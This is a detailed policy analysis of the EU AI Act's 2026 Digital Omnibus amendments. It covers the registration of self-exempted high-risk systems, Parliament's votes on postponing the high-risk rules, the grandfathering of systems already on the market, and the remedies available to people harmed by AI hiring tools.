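The signatories cited the Commission's estimated saving of €100 per company, which they called "severely disproportionate" to these harms. They doubted that it would improve European competitiveness at all.

The Commission reached its figure by assuming a company needs 2.5 hours on average to understand the requirements, register itself once and enter information on each of its systems. It valued an hour at €40, rounded up from the average labour cost in information services in 2020. To estimate how many companies would benefit, it started with the 222,750 companies in its training estimate. It assumed that a third of them also develop AI, that 10% of those have high-risk systems and that at most 20% of that group could claim an exemption. This leaves 1,485 companies and a total of €148,500 a year.

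The Commission cites no evidence for the one-third or the 20%. The 10% comes from an older estimate of the share of AI applications that are high-risk, which is not the same as the share of companies that make such applications. Like the training estimate, the total omits the smallest firms, which must include many AI start-ups. It also omits suppliers from outside the EU.

Some burdens on companies are missing too. A company may well pay a lawyer to read its reasons for claiming an exemption before it publishes them, and it must keep the entry up to date. It may also dislike appearing in a database built for high-risk systems, where journalists and competitors can look it up. On the other hand, the Commission counts the saving every year, although a company registers itself only once. Most of the intellectual work is in the assessment, which the company would have to write anyway.

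None of this is likely to make the saving large. If the true cost were ten times the estimate, the saving would still be about €1.5 million a year, or 0.5% of the lowest total the Commission gave for its AI amendments. If 75% of companies used AI, the EU's target for 2030, the same method would give a saving of €825,000.

The extra enforcement costs that the Commission left out could cancel the gain even if they were low. The same document values an hour of a national official's time at €30. At that rate, €148,500 buys 4,950 hours, or about 183 hours for each member state. If each country's authorities had to spend more than 23 extra working days a year searching for exempted systems without the database, taxpayers would lose more than companies gained. This comparison excludes any harm to people assessed by wrongly exempted systems.

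Even €100 would be too much to spend on registration if providers nearly always classified their systems correctly. The Commission effectively assumed that they would. It called the burden unjustified because exempted systems "do not pose significant risk", but that is the provider's own conclusion, and registration is meant to let others check it.

### How well companies classify their own systems

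Nobody could count abusive exemptions in February 2026, because the duty to register had not yet started to apply. The best recent evidence comes from a study that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published two months before the letter. Its researchers held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. They spoke to people who develop, sell or use AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, and to experts in those fields.

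The researchers had chosen systems that looked potentially high-risk. Some interviewees agreed, some disagreed and others could not decide. Interviewees discussing the same system sometimes classified it differently. A few gave reasons unrelated to the Act's definition. One thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because the company had already dealt with the risks.

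Several relied on the same argument as the maker of the CV-screening tool above, that a person takes the final decision. One interviewee, who worked on software for social insurance claims, saw the weakness in this argument. An official formally decides, but if that official "just presses the button" and accepts the suggestion, the decision is in a sense the AI's. The provider of a system that assesses young children's reading thought the system performed a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of something larger. That may be right, but software that measures a child's ability arguably evaluates the child, in which case the profiling rule would make it high-risk.

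Not all of the possible mistakes favoured the company. Two people developing a tool that transcribes and summarises conversations with benefit claimants considered it high-risk because it would contribute to decisions, although a company could plausibly have argued that it was preparatory. Another interviewee thought that everything used in recruitment was inherently high-risk. One expert worried that classification would come to depend on company culture, with cautious firms taking on duties that bolder ones avoided. This is close to the unfair competition that the signatories predicted, and it could happen without any company being dishonest.

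FRA also found that none of the providers or deployers it interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some looked for bias. This is a serious problem for self-exemption, because a company can hardly judge that its system poses no significant risk to rights if it has never examined those risks systematically.

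These interviews were few and took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before official guidance existed. No court or regulator had ruled on the systems either, so the researchers could not say how many answers were wrong. Some interviewees may have had no part in their company's legal decisions. Better guidance should reduce the confusion. The German initiative appliedAI found similar uncertainty in 2023, when it reviewed more than 100 business systems and could not tell whether 40% of them were high-risk. That survey is now mostly of historical interest because the exemption was not yet in the Act.

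There is good evidence that companies will misclassify systems, but much less that they will do so deliberately. The closest evidence of evasion concerns the Act's definition of AI rather than its high-risk classification. A provider of employment software told the researchers that the definition encourages people to say they "just have, you know, regression tools", which can be equally harmful. Registration would not expose companies that say this. It is better suited to catching honest errors, because a company that believes its own reasoning has no motive to hide it.

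The database can also help the Commission correct the rule itself. Article 6(7) obliges the Commission to delete any of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. FRA recommended that the Commission and national authorities gather such evidence partly from the registered exemptions, and that the Commission consider deleting conditions that providers interpret too broadly. Without registration, the Commission would still have had to act on evidence, but would have lost its most systematic source. This would also have hurt industry, because the Commission needs evidence before it can add a condition that exempts more systems.

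### The case for deletion and a middle course

Supporters of deletion said little about any of this. In December 2025 the telecoms associations Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) listed the "(non) registration of non-high risk AI use cases" among the changes they said rightly simplified the Act. They gave no further argument and spent most of their paper on deadlines. The law firm Morrison Foerster argued more fully in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change would relieve "a vast number of businesses" of a disproportionate burden, since the systems pose no significant risk and providers would still document their assessments.

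Morrison Foerster's estimate of a vast number of businesses is hard to reconcile with the Commission's maximum of 1,485. The relief is trivial if the Commission is right, whereas large-scale use of the exemption would strengthen the case for a public record of it. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed deletion on grounds of accountability, according to a summary on Mondaq.

The European Economic and Social Committee's compromise of registration or notification where necessary would have kept some outside check. The key points of its opinion, in *Digital Omnibus*, call for "appropriate transparency mechanisms" towards national authorities. Notification would give inspectors the list they need and make it riskier for a company to claim an exemption it could not defend. Notification would not help rejected applicants, trade unions or competitors, who would have to rely on the authority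 to notice a bad exemption on its own.

Notifying an authority confidentially would not save companies much money either. A provider would have to supply much the same information as on a public form, which should take about as long. The company would mainly avoid publicity, which the Commission had not counted as a cost.

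## March 2026: what Parliament voted for and the dispute over delay

Within seven weeks of the letter on registration, the Council and Parliament had both decided to keep the duty to register. They had also both decided to postpone the high-risk rules, a delay that many of the same organisations had opposed since July 2025. The critics won no concessions on the delay, and the Council and Parliament chose the same new dates.

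### Three decisions in two weeks

The member states' governments agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026. On 18 March, Parliament's Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees adopted a joint report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The plenary voted in favour on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, and sent the bill back to the committees so they could negotiate with the Council.

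The two committees' rapporteurs, the members who draft reports and negotiate for their committees, were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. In the explanatory statement accompanying their report, they called postponement necessary because the standards, the guidelines and the arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were all late. They wanted fixed dates for "legal certainty and predictability".

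Kokalari and McNamara stressed different things in public. In the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026), Kokalari wanted to give companies more time and complained of duplicative rules. Kokalari asked for "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules" in the European Parliament's release after the committee vote, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. That is close to the wording nearly 50 chief executives had used the previous July. In the same release, McNamara welcomed a compromise that "at least the centrist parties" could accept and singled out its new ban on "nudifier" apps, but did not mention the delay.

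The report changed in committee. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* judged that the first draft made only minor amendments to the Commission's proposal. The rapporteurs' statement lists their own adjustments, including those on staff training and sensitive data, but does not mention the changes to registration or the product laws. Those two changes probably came from bargaining between the political groups. The rapporteurs also declared that the report included input from six campaign groups, charities and research institutes, among them EDRi and Access Now, and from more than twice as many companies and business associations.

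The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) names every member who took part in the final vote. Sorted by group, the result was:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 101 | 2 | 3 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 74 | 0 | 0 |
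| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 12 |
| Greens/EFA | 38 | 7 | 3 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| The Left | 9 | 25 | 3 |
| Non-attached members | 15 | 11 | 0 |

The Left was the only group in which most members voted against. The vote total exaggerates how far the other groups agreed, because the package contained something for nearly everyone. This was clearest among the Greens, most of whom voted for the position in March. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that in the June debate on the final law, both the Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". A member could oppose reopening the Act and still prefer to enter negotiations with a position that restored registration and proposed a new ban.

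The European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026) also records votes on single amendments. The amendment that kept the registration duty in Article 6 passed by 444 votes to 176, with 12 abstentions. The amendment that removed product laws from the AI Act's direct requirements passed by 548 to 74, with 13 abstentions. Loosening the rules for products therefore had considerably more support than keeping the public record of self-exemptions.

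The fixed start dates passed without a recorded vote. The Left's amendments on the start dates and on the exemption for systems already on the market won 66 and 76 votes. Groups on the right also tried to rewrite both provisions, but none of their versions won more than 196 votes. On the Patriots' amendment to the start dates, all but one of the EPP members who voted did so with the centre-left, the liberals, the Greens and The Left. The plenary also rejected, by 427 votes to 206, a Patriots proposal that would have gone further in companies' favour by giving small mid-caps and smaller firms simplified ways to meet parts of the rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging and conformity assessment.

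### The positions compared

The Council kept most of the Commission's bill, mainly changing the dates and the provisions on registration and sensitive data, while Parliament changed more. The last column of this table follows the text Parliament adopted on 26 March, P10_TA(2026)0098.

| Subject | 2024 Act | Commission | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that support is ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
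| Start for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of self-exemptions | Required, with nine items of information | Abolished | Required | Required, with seven items |
| Product AI | Directly under the Act if the product law is in Section A of Annex I | No change of section | No change of section | All Section A laws move to Section B, so sectoral law comes first |
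| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Providers of high-risk systems, where strictly necessary | Any provider or deployer, where necessary | Any provider or deployer, where strictly necessary | Any provider or deployer, under tighter conditions than the Commission's |
| Staff training | Companies must ensure sufficient AI literacy | Governments and the Commission encourage it | As the Commission | Companies must support it, with no set level |
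| Small mid-caps | No special treatment | Concessions that smaller firms already have | As the Commission | As the Commission, with exceptions on fines |

Parliament was stricter than the Commission on registration, although it cut the summary of grounds and the list of member states from each entry. It also kept a training duty on companies, which would have to "take measures to support the improvement of AI literacy" among their staff but would not have to guarantee that any individual reached a particular level. It specified that only biases likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination could justify processing sensitive data.

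Some of the stricter amendments attracted less notice. Parliament gave makers of existing generative systems until 2 November 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated, instead of 2 February 2027 as the Commission had proposed. It also narrowed the Commission's proposed concession on fines for small mid-caps. The AI Act caps each fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, except that small and medium-sized companies get the lower cap. The Commission wanted to give small mid-caps the lower cap throughout. Parliament's amendment leaves out the paragraph on banned practices, where the caps are €35 million and 7%, so the higher cap would apparently still apply there. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that used a banned system would then have faced a fine of up to €35 million instead of €7 million.

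Another amendment concerned suppliers of general-purpose models. Many makers of hiring tools build on another company's large model and can hardly document the accuracy or weaknesses of something they did not train. Parliament wanted model suppliers to disclose known limitations and failure modes, allow reasonable access for testing, and give these companies enough technical documentation to assess compliance. Suppliers who refused would risk fines. The amendment kept an exception from the 2024 Act for an initial provider that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. It isn't clear whether a model supplier could avoid the new duty in the same way, by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of use.

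Parliament's position was looser than the Commission's mainly because it moved toys, medical devices, machinery and the other Section A products under their own sectoral laws. A smaller concession would let public bodies and others that must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights copy or cross-refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment they already have to write.

All of these comparisons are with the Commission's bill. Compared with the 2024 Act, Parliament's position meant later rules, shorter registration entries, a weaker training duty and wider use of sensitive data. Its main additions to the Act were the new ban and the duty on model suppliers. Supporters' claim that Parliament had restored safeguards and critics' claim that it had weakened the law could therefore both be true.

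### How a movable start became a fixed one

The Commission had wanted to decide when companies had enough help to comply. It could have taken into account harmonised standards, its own guidelines, or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission writes when standards are missing. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) describes the resulting delay as "up to 16 months". That maximum applied to Annex III systems, while Annex I systems could be delayed by up to 12 months.

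The Commission's confirmation could only have made the rules start before their final deadline. If it had come on 1 December 2026, the rules for hiring tools would have started on 1 June 2027. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to them, because the six months would have ended after the final deadline of 2 December 2027. For products, the equivalent cut-off for confirmation was 2 August 2027.

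Parliament removed this mechanism and kept the two final deadlines, which are the dates CCIA Europe had asked for. They are also the latest dates the Commission's plan allowed, although Parliament presented them as a way to avoid further delay. Fixing the dates gave everyone more certainty than the Commission's plan, but the people these systems assess lost the chance of the rules applying earlier.

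It is hard to say how much that chance was worth. The Commission was already late with its own guidelines and under pressure from industry, so it might have waited until the deadlines made its decision irrelevant. The movable date would also have made planning difficult, because a company could not have known in early 2026 whether it had twelve months left or twenty. Once the Commission confirmed, the maker of a hiring tool would have had only six months to finish. In comments that the Council collected from governments in late February, Ireland said it preferred "fixed predictable timeline extensions" and considered them essential for everyone involved.

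The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and 12 months for Annex I systems, such as medical devices. The high-risk rules now apply to Annex III systems 40 months after the AI Act entered into force, instead of 24, and to Annex I systems after 48 months, instead of 36. The gap between the two dates shrinks from 12 months to eight.

The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements, and almost all the obligations of providers and deployers, including the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act's bans and its rules on general-purpose models already applied and stayed in force. Parliament also made an exception for Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The 2024 Act had set a deadline of 2 February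 2026 for these guidelines, and Parliament saw no reason to give the Commission more time.

### Systems already on the market

The delay may be permanent for some systems, because Article 111 exempts those placed on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission tied this cut-off to the new start dates and Parliament accepted that, so for Annex III systems it moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

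Suppose two companies, Alba and Borea, have separately developed CV-screening tools that work the same way. Alba sells its first copy on 15 November 2027 and Borea on 15 January 2028. Borea must meet all the high-risk requirements before that sale, and its customers must oversee the tool and tell applicants they are using it.

Neither Alba nor the private employers that buy its tool have to do any of this. Applicants rejected with the help of Borea's tool have rights under the high-risk rules that those rejected with the help of Alba's identical tool lack. Under the original timetable, both tools would have reached the market more than a year after the cut-off, so both would have had to comply.

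The companies in this example have to be separate because the Commission's recital 21, which the European Parliament's committee report reproduces, would extend the exemption to every unit of the same "type and model" once one unit is lawfully on the market. Alba could therefore sell one copy in November 2027, a second in January 2028 and thousands more in 2029 without any additional certification.

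Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but impose no duties. This one's wording comes from physical products, where a type and model are easy to identify. It is much less clear whether an online hiring service that its maker updates every two weeks is still the same model after a year. Parliament's Committee on Culture and Education, which advised on the bill, wanted to delete the recital, but the plenary left it unchanged.

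Much then depends on what counts as a significant change. The 2024 Act's recitals say the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. But a tool like Alba's never had a conformity assessment, so there is no plan to compare later changes with. Replacing the underlying model with a newer one would probably be significant, and correcting a spelling mistake in the menu would not. Retraining the same model on another year's applications could plausibly count as either.

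This gives Alba an incentive to avoid thorough repairs. If it discovers that its tool marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, fixing the problem thoroughly might end the exemption and bring in every high-risk requirement at once. A quick patch, or no repair, would be cheaper. Equality law would still give Alba's customers a reason to demand a better tool, but only if somebody noticed the problem.

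Alba's gains are limited. The exemption does not cover the Act's bans. A city council that bought the tool would have an unregulated system for 32 months at most, because systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. AI products also age quickly, so a company that froze its design in 2027 to avoid the rules might have little worth selling by 2030. Large employers may refuse to buy a hiring tool without a CE marking.

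There is also a respectable reason for such an exemption. EU product law commonly lets goods stay in use if they were lawful when they reached the market, because sellers and buyers relied on the rules of the time. Parliament and the Council had accepted that principle for AI in 2024, but it does not explain why the cut-off had to move. Anyone who released a hiring tool after August 2026 would have known for two years that strict rules were coming. Legislators could have postponed the rules to December 2027 and left the cut-off at August 2026. Companies would still have had the extra sixteen months, but tools sold in between would have had to comply from December 2027 instead of being permanently exempt.

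### How far the standards had come

Supporters of the delay argued mainly that the technical standards were not ready, and they were right about that. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, by the end of April 2025. In March 2026 no harmonised standard under the AI Act was ready for companies to use.

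The most advanced standard, on quality management systems, went out for public comment as a draft at the end of October 2025. That month the standards bodies also adopted exceptional measures to speed up their work, aiming to finish the key standards by the end of 2026. After the comment stage, experts must revise a draft and the standards bodies must approve and publish it. Companies that follow a standard gain the legal presumption of compliance only when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Parliament was therefore cautious when it warned in its 18 March release that key standards "may not be finalised" by 2 August, since most had no realistic prospect of being finished by then.

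The draft quality management standard would have helped the maker of a CV-screening tool organise its procedures and responsibilities. It could not settle the harder questions of how accurate a ranking must be or when training data represents applicants well enough. Other standards covered those questions, and they were further behind.

If the key standards arrived on their target date at the end of 2026 and the Commission confirmed them at once, its formula would start the Annex III rules around the end of June 2027. The fixed date gave companies another five months. If the standards slipped to the middle of 2027, both approaches would start the rules at about the same time. If they arrived any later, companies would have less than the six months the Commission thought they needed, and both legislators would face another request for postponement. Parliament recognised this risk and added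 a recital that the Commission "should ensure" standards and other support were in place in time, but it attached no consequence if they were not.

### The arguments over delay

The critics' first complaint was that people would go unprotected for longer. Until December 2027, the AI Act would not require an employer to tell applicants that a high-risk tool had ranked them, and its data rules would not require anyone to check the tool for bias. The delay would also postpone regulation of systems like the Danish benefit fraud system that Amnesty criticised. Supporters could answer that data protection and equality law continued to apply. But those laws mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong, whereas the high-risk rules are supposed to make companies look for problems before the first sale.

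The high-risk rules had never applied, so the delay would leave an applicant in September 2026 no worse off than one in September 2025. "Rollback" therefore describes the delay less well than it would describe a repeal. Applicants would still lose a protection the EU had promised in 2024, which is a real loss, particularly as the use of these tools was growing.

Supporters of the delay replied that rules without standards or supervisors would have given people little protection in practice. Small firms without lawyers to interpret the Act's vaguer terms might overspend, guess, or leave the market. Some member states had not named the authorities responsible for enforcing the rules. In its comments to the Council, Ireland asked the other governments to consider a German idea to extend the deadline for settling national supervision, or to delay infringement proceedings against countries that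 missed it.

That reply is strong, but it also shows who was responsible for the delay. The Commission was late with its guidelines, governments were late in designating their authorities, and the standards bodies were late with the standards. The Commission and the governments then helped to decide on the extension. Job applicants and benefit claimants would bear much of the resulting harm, though they had no part in causing the delay.

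The lack of standards also justifies less of the delay than its supporters implied. Standards are voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways. The shortage of independent assessors mattered for many products and for biometric systems, which need an outside assessment if no standards exist. It did not affect hiring tools, because their providers carry out the assessment themselves.

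Some of the postponed duties need no technical standard. Even without an agreed measure of accuracy, an employer can tell its workers that it is introducing a high-risk system, appoint a trained person to oversee it and keep the logs. A city council can write down which groups a tool will affect and how they can complain. Legislators could have started these duties in August 2026 and postponed only the technical ones. The objection is that deployers depend on providers. An employer cannot follow instructions that the software company has not yet had to write, and a council would struggle to assess a tool whose maker does not have to disclose its error rates. A partial start would therefore have been untidy, but employers do not need documents from anyone else to tell workers about a system.

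Businesses had suggested another compromise, under which companies would have had to make an honest attempt to comply from August 2026 but authorities would have suspended fines for a year. This would have kept the original cut-off in Article 111 and let inspectors and companies learn what the vague terms meant in practice. But suspending fines would not have protected companies from lawsuits by customers or competitors, and cautious firms might still have withdrawn products that they could not confidently certify.

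The complaint that the delay is unfair to companies that prepared is easier to assess. A firm that prepared for the 2024 Act's August 2026 deadline had already spent money on documentation, testing and staff. A rival that did nothing could put off that spending for another sixteen months or, if it sold its tool before December 2027, for as long as the design stayed the same. The firm that prepared would not lose its whole investment, because it would need the same work for its next product and could advertise its preparation to nervous customers. But it would have been better off waiting, which may discourage companies from preparing for the EU's next deadline.

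Both sides appealed to legal certainty. Fixed dates do provide more of it than a movable one, which is why Ireland, CCIA Europe and Parliament's rapporteurs all preferred them. But much of the uncertainty in March 2026 came from the proposal to change the law. On the day of the plenary vote, the original deadline for hiring tools, 2 August, was a little over four months away and still legally in force. If negotiations with the Council failed or continued past that date, the rules would start as planned, without standards and with hardly anyone ready. A prudent company therefore had to keep preparing for 2 August, even though Parliament and the Council had both voted to abandon that date.

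## March 2026: CDT Europe's argument about remedies for people harmed

On 18 March 2026, the day of the committee vote, CDT Europe staff members Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) argued in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* that the AI Act had never given people enough remedies when a system harms them, and that none of the changes under discussion would give them more. The dispute over dates, by contrast, was about when companies must start looking for problems in their own systems.

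### The argument in five steps

Written out as premises, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The AI Act gives individuals a right to complain and a right to an explanation, and both are weak.
2. Legislators stopped there deliberately, because they believed that other laws already gave people effective remedies.
3. They were mistaken. Each of the other laws has gaps, and the Commission withdrew the proposal that was supposed to fill them.
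4. People who rely on those laws need information that companies hold, and the Act's documentation and registration duties make companies produce some of it.
5. Weakening these duties therefore does more damage than it would if people had good remedies elsewhere.

The second step is easy to verify in the recital that introduces the complaint right. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 170* states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems harm. The third step is harder to verify because Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, drawing on CDT Europe's research, list the shortcomings of each law but do not show how a claim would proceed under any of them.

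Suppose Ines, an accountant who spent three years at home with small children, applies for a job at a supermarket chain that uses the CV-screening tool. She is rejected eleven minutes later. She suspects that the tool marks down gaps in work history, which would disadvantage women more often than men. In principle, she could consider seven routes to a remedy, one of which never became law.

| Route | Directed at | What the claimant must show | Evidence available, and when |
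|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act complaint (Article 85) | Market surveillance authority | Grounds to think someone has broken the Act | None guaranteed |
| AI Act explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | A significant, harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | An explanation before suing, with no set deadline |
| GDPR | Whoever controls the data | That it holds her data; for an explanation, also an automated decision | Her own data, normally within a month |
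| Equality law | Employer | Facts from which a court may presume discrimination | Little before trial, depending on national law |
| Representative Actions Directive | Trader, sued by an approved organisation | A breach of a listed EU law that harms consumers | By court order, during the case |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | A defect, a listed type of damage and a causal link | By court order, after suing, if the claim is plausible |
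| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Provider or deployer | Fault and damage, with help in proving the link | By court order, before suing, if the claim is plausible |

### The AI Act's own two rights

Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain under Article 85, so a trade union could complain for Ines. The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under its own procedures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier object that the authority need not reply or investigate, and that the complainant has no right to go to court if it does neither. Companies are treated better, because Article 99 guarantees them "effective judicial remedies and due process" before an authority can fine them, according to the consolidated text in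 Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

The objection describes Article 85 accurately, though national administrative law may let Ines challenge an authority that ignores her. Authorities could also adopt procedures that promise complainants a reply. Sacchetto and Carrer (2026), in *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, an analysis for the Italian digital rights group Hermes Center, recommended a national framework coordinated with EU law. But even a diligent authority could only make the software company repair the tool or pay a fine, which would not get Ines the job or any money.

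Article 86 is more useful to her. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Rejection for a job should qualify, even if a recruiter made the final decision, provided the recruiter relied on the tool's output.

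Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that scholars read this right more narrowly than its drafters may have intended. One reason is Article 86(3), which applies the right only where EU law does not already provide it. According to an opinion piece published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 matters only when the GDPR gives the person no explanation. BEUC was more positive. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) counts Article 86 as a success of BEUC's campaigning, because people cannot challenge a decision they do not understand.

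It is unclear when Ines could first use the right. Article 86 is not in the three sections that Parliament voted to postpone, which suggests that it applies from 2 August 2026. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry with a model letter for requesting an explanation, gave that date before the Omnibus. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and Parliament voted to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *User/subject right in Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The later date is probably safer to assume, since an employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk before then.

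Even then, the employer would only have to explain its decision about Ines, not how the tool scored other women.

### Data protection law

Under the GDPR, Ines can ask the supermarket for the personal data it holds on her, which should include any score the tool gave her. The supermarket must generally answer within one month, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), and can take two more if the request is complex. If it refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority or go directly to court.

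Her complaint would give her stronger rights than one under the AI Act. The data protection authority must tell her about its progress or outcome within three months, and she can take the authority to court if it doesn't. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in cases involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. European Law Blog (2024) discusses what the rulings mean for how authorities handle complaints. In May 2025 Lazaro Cabrera moderated a debate on whether market surveillance authorities should treat AI complaints in the same way, at the CPDP conference panel *Effective Remedies for AI-Induced Harms*.

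Whether Ines can also demand an explanation depends on what the recruiter did. The GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and an employer can reply that a person made the final decision. Another SCHUFA ruling from the same day weakens that reply. The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A CV score that recruiters almost always follow would probably count too, although the case involved a separate scoring company, not an employer using its own software.

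A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* of February 2025, settled much of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the person must be told, in terms they can understand, which of their data the company used and how. Saying how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving a complex formula is not. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

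This would help Ines considerably. She could ask whether she would have made the shortlist without the three-year gap, and get an answer before suing anyone. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier mention neither ruling and understate how much the GDPR can now help a claimant. They are more persuasive about the "problem of many hands", in which the companies involved in an AI system can each blame another. This affects applicants less than most people, because the employer who chose the tool is normally responsible for the data and is the obvious one to approach first.

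The GDPR stops helping Ines when she needs to compare herself with other applicants. An employer's answer might show that the gap cost her the job, but to prove indirect discrimination she must show that such gaps count against women more than men. The other applicants' scores are their personal data, not hers. A court can order an employer to disclose them after weighing everyone's privacy, but only as part of a case. The *European equality law review* (2026) includes an article on the same conflict in France, where people trying to prove racial discrimination have met data protection objections.

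Compensation is also uncertain. The GDPR provides it for damage caused by a breach of data protection rules, so Ines would have to find such a breach as well as an unfair rejection. Awards can be small. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts from Luxembourg* describes a January 2025 judgment, under the parallel rules for EU institutions, that ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his data. The case was under appeal.

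### Equality law

Equality law directly covers the wrong Ines suspects. EU directives forbid employers to use an apparently neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Ines doesn't have to prove that the supermarket or the software company meant to discriminate. She has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the supermarket must then prove there was none.

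Lazaro Cabrera and Maier praise this shift of the burden of proof and want something similar in other cases involving AI. But they argue that opaque algorithms push it "to its limits", because a claimant may not be able to establish even the initial facts. Rejected job applicants had this problem long before AI. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview or an explanation. The Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave her no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts pointing to discrimination.

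An older judgment, *Danfoss* (1989), is more encouraging. Women in a Danish company earned less on average than men under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The Court decided that the employer therefore had to prove that its system did not discriminate. A claimant who could show that a hiring tool shortlisted far fewer women than men could make the same argument, but Ines has evidence only of her own rejection.

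A Dutch dispute shows how this works with software. Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, complained that her university's exam-monitoring program had trouble detecting her face. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to disprove it. In October 2023 the Institute accepted the university's evidence from its exam records, but found that the university had discriminated by handling her complaint carelessly. EuroDIG's *AI & non-discrimination in digital spaces* (2025) calls Pocornie the first person in the Netherlands to establish case law on algorithmic discrimination, which is true even though she lost her claim about the software.

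The case supports both sides. Pocornie, a member of the public, shifted the burden of proof without seeing any code. But she could watch the program fail and compare her experience with published research on face detection, while Ines cannot watch the tool rank her. The defendant also held the records that decided Pocornie's case, as the supermarket and its supplier would in Ines's.

Lazaro Cabrera and Maier do not discuss how opacity can also hurt an employer. Once a court presumes discrimination, an employer who cannot explain its own tool will struggle to rebut the presumption. Ines's main difficulty comes before that point. Mezei and Träger, in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, describe systemic under-enforcement, in which few people bring cases because opaque systems make discrimination hard to detect. Grozdanovski (2025), in *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act*, examines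 what claimants can learn before trial under several of these laws and finds that the laws provide transparency selectively rather than automatically.

She may also run out of time. Germany's equality act, as passed in 2006, gives rejected applicants two months to claim compensation from the employer in writing. If Ines wrote to the supermarket on the day of her rejection and it took the full month to send her data, she would have one month left to claim. If it took the two extra months as well, she would have to claim before she knew what the tool had done.

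### Collective actions

Lazaro Cabrera and Maier see more promise in cases that organisations bring for many people at once. The Representative Actions Directive lets approved bodies, usually consumer associations, seek an injunction or compensation when a trader breaks one of the EU laws the directive lists, which include the GDPR and the AI Act. An association with data on thousands of decisions could spot a pattern that no individual could see, and it could pay for a statistician.

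CDT Europe's main reservation is that such cases are expensive and hard to fund, and the directive leaves each country to decide how to reduce the cost. Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that member states also choose whether courts or administrative bodies handle the cases, and that consumers may have to opt in to a case in one country and opt out in another.

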